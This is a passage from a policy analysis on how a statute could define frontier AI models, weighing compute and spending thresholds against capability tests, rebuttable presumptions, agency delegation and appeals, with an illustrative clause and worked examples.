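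Choosing between a company threshold and a model threshold is easier if the law separates duties that concern the whole company from those that concern a single model. Security, staff vetting and incident reporting concern the whole company, so a company threshold suits them. Pre-release testing concerns one model, and a small firm's model may need it as much as a large firm's.

#### A compute filter followed by capability tests

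Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what a developer must do about the risks. Once a model passed the compute threshold, the regulator would learn that it exists and the developer would have to study its risks. The regulator could also require precautions at this stage, as long as it lifted them if testing showed they were unnecessary.

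This order also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a perverse incentive not to look for those abilities. With a compute filter, the duty to test begins regardless of what the developer knows about the model's abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less convinced that compute can remain a useful filter. They note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although it probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also raise a problem that no counting rule has solved. If a covered model produces a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, the law would have to specify whether the new model is also covered, which is harder to decide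 if people did half the work.

Anthropic's 2026 models support these doubts about compute thresholds. A compute threshold is still worth having, because nothing else gives such early warning of a large training run, but it can't be the only way a model comes under the law. An agency also needs to be able to test capable models that fall below the threshold.

#### "And" or "or"

Joining two tests with "and" covers fewer models, and joining them with "or" covers more. Suppose each test misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly catches 10 of every 100 harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the combinations work out as follows:

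| Rule | Dangerous models missed, per 100 | Harmless models caught, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 20 | 10 |
| Both tests ("and") | 36 | 1 |
| Either test is enough ("or") | 4 | 19 |

Joining the public and private criteria with "or" makes sense when coverage imposes little burden. Registering 19 harmless models is a small burden compared with missing 20 dangerous ones, as "and" would, instead of four. "And" makes more sense for a duty that could delay a release for months.

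The calculation overstates the benefit of joining tests with "or" if the tests miss the same models. A cheap distilled model will usually fall below both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, so joining those two does little to catch it. Joining a compute threshold with a capability test does much more, because the capability test doesn't depend on how much compute or money the developer used.

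#### Presumption with rebuttal

A rebuttable presumption requires the developer, which knows more about its model than the agency does, to prove that the model qualifies for an exception. The EU uses such a presumption for models above 10^25 FLOP, and the electricity regulator's 100-kilovolt rule works similarly.

The presumption should depend on something the developer can disprove. A developer can show that its model scores below a published cut-off, but it would struggle to show that the model poses no risk. For a model below the compute threshold, the agency should instead have to show that the model meets the criteria. Otherwise, every small developer would need a lawyer and an evaluation budget to prove that the law did not apply to it.

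The statute also needs a deadline for the agency's answer. Without one, a developer with a good case might have to comply before the agency responds.

#### Power to move the line both ways

An agency needs the power to lower a compute threshold when algorithms improve and to raise it when it covers too many harmless models. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold might need to fall if more people became able and willing to misuse AI, and could rise if society became better at withstanding attacks.

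Congress can grant this power if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a clear policy and limits on its authority. This standard is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws for lacking such guidance, both in 1935, and has upheld instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers objected that the law defined universal phone service as an "evolving" level of service that the FCC could redefine. The Court thought this almost inevitable when technology changes, and upheld the law because it still required any subsidised service to be essential, widely used and affordable.

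A definition of frontier AI can follow the same pattern by naming the relevant harms and letting the agency update how it tests for them. The definition should also set a range for any number the agency can change. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so a drafter has some reason to give more guidance than current law requires.

In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that giving such powers to agencies independent of the president raises substantial constitutional questions. A department that answers to the president, such as Commerce, is therefore a safer choice than a new independent commission. But each new president could then change the threshold more easily, which is a good reason to require published explanations and a notice period.

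#### Published criteria and confidential questions

The law should require the agency to publish which skills it tests, the cut-off scores, how it combines the scores, and how much computing power it allows for each test, but the agency can keep the questions secret. Bar examiners similarly publish the subjects and the pass mark but not next year's questions.

If the test questions are secret, a developer in a dispute can't show that one was faulty, and even a benchmark as widely used as MMLU contained errors. The developer's lawyers and outside experts should be able to see the relevant questions under a confidentiality order. The agency can then retire those questions.

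#### Appeal and exit

In horse racing, a trainer accused of doping can go to arbitration, then to an administrative judge, then ask the FTC to take the case, and then go to a federal court. FBT Gibbons notes that suspensions and fines stay in force throughout. A small AI developer could run out of money during an appeals process that long. A single appeal, either to the agency's head or directly to a court, would be better, with the court able to suspend a duty that would do lasting harm. Suspending every duty automatically would be a mistake, because a developer could then release a dangerous model simply by appealing.

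Developers also need a way for a model's designation to end. It could expire after a fixed time unless the agency renewed it. The agency could easily justify renewal for a model that could still help someone build a biological weapon, but would find it hard to do so if it had listed the model only because it was among the best at the time.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and does not come from any law or bill. It is meant for a regime in which a *registered developer* must report incidents, protect its models and maintain a risk framework, and a *designated model* also needs outside testing before release.

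Under this draft definition, a developer must register with the Agency if it has decided to train, is training, or still offers or uses a general-purpose AI model of its own that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or if it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI models in the past 12 months. The operations counted include all later training by the developer, its affiliates and its formal partners, and the training of any stronger model of theirs whose outputs they used to train the model. The Agency must publish criteria for identifying models that could seriously help someone to kill many people or disable essential services, or that could escape human control. The criteria must state the benchmarks, the cut-off scores, how the scores combine and the computing budget for each test. A standards body that admits independent experts and developers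 of every size may propose criteria, and the Agency may adopt, change or reject them, or write its own. A proposal has no legal effect until the Agency adopts a dated version. Before doing so, the Agency must allow 30 days for comment and publish its reasons, the alternatives it considered and the models each alternative would cover. A model above the computing threshold is designated unless its developer shows that it does not meet the criteria, and the Agency must decide within 60 days of receiving the developer's evidence. After hearing the developer, the Agency may also designate any other model that it shows to meet the criteria. The Agency chooses the evaluator, and pays for the tests if the developer spends less than $50 million a year on AI. With 90 days' notice, it may move the computing threshold to any point between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and the spending threshold to any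 point between $500 million and $5 billion. It may keep test questions secret, but a developer's lawyers and outside experts may see the relevant questions in a dispute, under a confidentiality order. A developer may challenge any decision in a federal court, which may suspend it. A designation ends after two years unless the Agency renews it, and a developer may leave the register 12 months after it stops meeting both registration tests.

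Paragraph 4 follows *Sunshine Anthracite* because the private body makes proposals that the Agency can rewrite. The body cannot investigate or punish anyone, so a Supreme Court ruling against the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers should not affect the clause.

The range for the compute threshold in paragraph 7 is deliberately narrow. The Agency could not use it to keep up with better algorithms for long, but it doesn't need to, because paragraph 6 deals with efficient models individually. The compute threshold only has to give early warning of large training runs.

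### The three developers under the clause

Assume the Agency has adopted the invented benchmark from the worked example, with its cut-off of 80.

| Developer | Registered | Designated model |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, first release (8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, score 82) | Yes, on compute and spending | Yes |
| Incumbent, after the update (1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, score 88) | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, score 76) | Yes, on compute and spending | Presumed, but it can probably rebut this |
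| Open-weight lab (3 × 10^24 FLOP, score 84) | No | Only if the Agency finds and tests the model |

The incumbent has to register when it decides to train its model, unless its spending has already required it to. Its first release, which the current American compute thresholds would not cover, gets an outside test. The later update doesn't change its status, so nobody has to work out the day its total compute passed 10^26 operations.

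If the incumbent persuaded the standards body to propose a cut-off of 83, the incumbent's first release would escape designation but the open-weight lab's model would not. Paragraph 4 would not prevent the proposal, but the Agency would have to publish that result before adopting the cut-off. The lab would have 30 days to object.

If its rebuttal succeeded, the start-up would remain registered but could release its weaker model without an outside test. Whether the rebuttal succeeds depends on how precise the benchmark is. If the margin of error is three points either way, a score of 76 means a true score between 73 and 79, and the rebuttal should succeed. With a margin of five points, the true score could be as high as 81. The clause doesn't specify whether the Agency should use the best estimate or the top of the range. The top of the range is more cautious and fits the requirement that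 the developer prove its case, but the criteria should state which figure applies before testing begins.

The open-weight lab neither trains a large enough model nor spends enough to register. Paragraph 2 doesn't change this, because the stronger model the lab distilled belongs to the incumbent, an unrelated company. The Agency can designate the lab's model based on its score of 84, and would pay for the tests.

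### Where the clause still fails

The Agency would probably learn about the open-weight lab's model from its public release. By then anyone could have downloaded it, and a duty to test before release would apply only to the next version. The Agency could lower the compute threshold to 10^24 so that the lab had to register before training. But many developers of ordinary models would then have to register too, and a more efficient lab could still fall below the new threshold the following year.

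The clause covers models and their developers, so it doesn't clearly apply to a group that combines several existing models into a more capable system without training any itself. Adding "or system" to paragraph 6 would help, but the drafter would then have to decide whether the duties belong to the system's builder or to the companies whose models it uses.

A foreign developer with no business in the United States could ignore a designation. The Agency might be able to stop American companies from hosting the model, if another law gave it that power, but it could not make the developer report incidents or protect its next model.

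The clause also depends on the Agency to assess proposed criteria and adopt final ones. An agency without enough engineers might adopt whatever the standards body proposed, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that a court would not strike down the result for that reason alone. Outsiders could at least challenge the published reasons and alternatives. If the Agency never adopted any criteria, developers of models above 10^25 operations would have no cut-off to use in rebutting the presumption, and no model below that threshold could be designated. A drafter could set a deadline for the first criteria and let developers sue if the Agency missed it.
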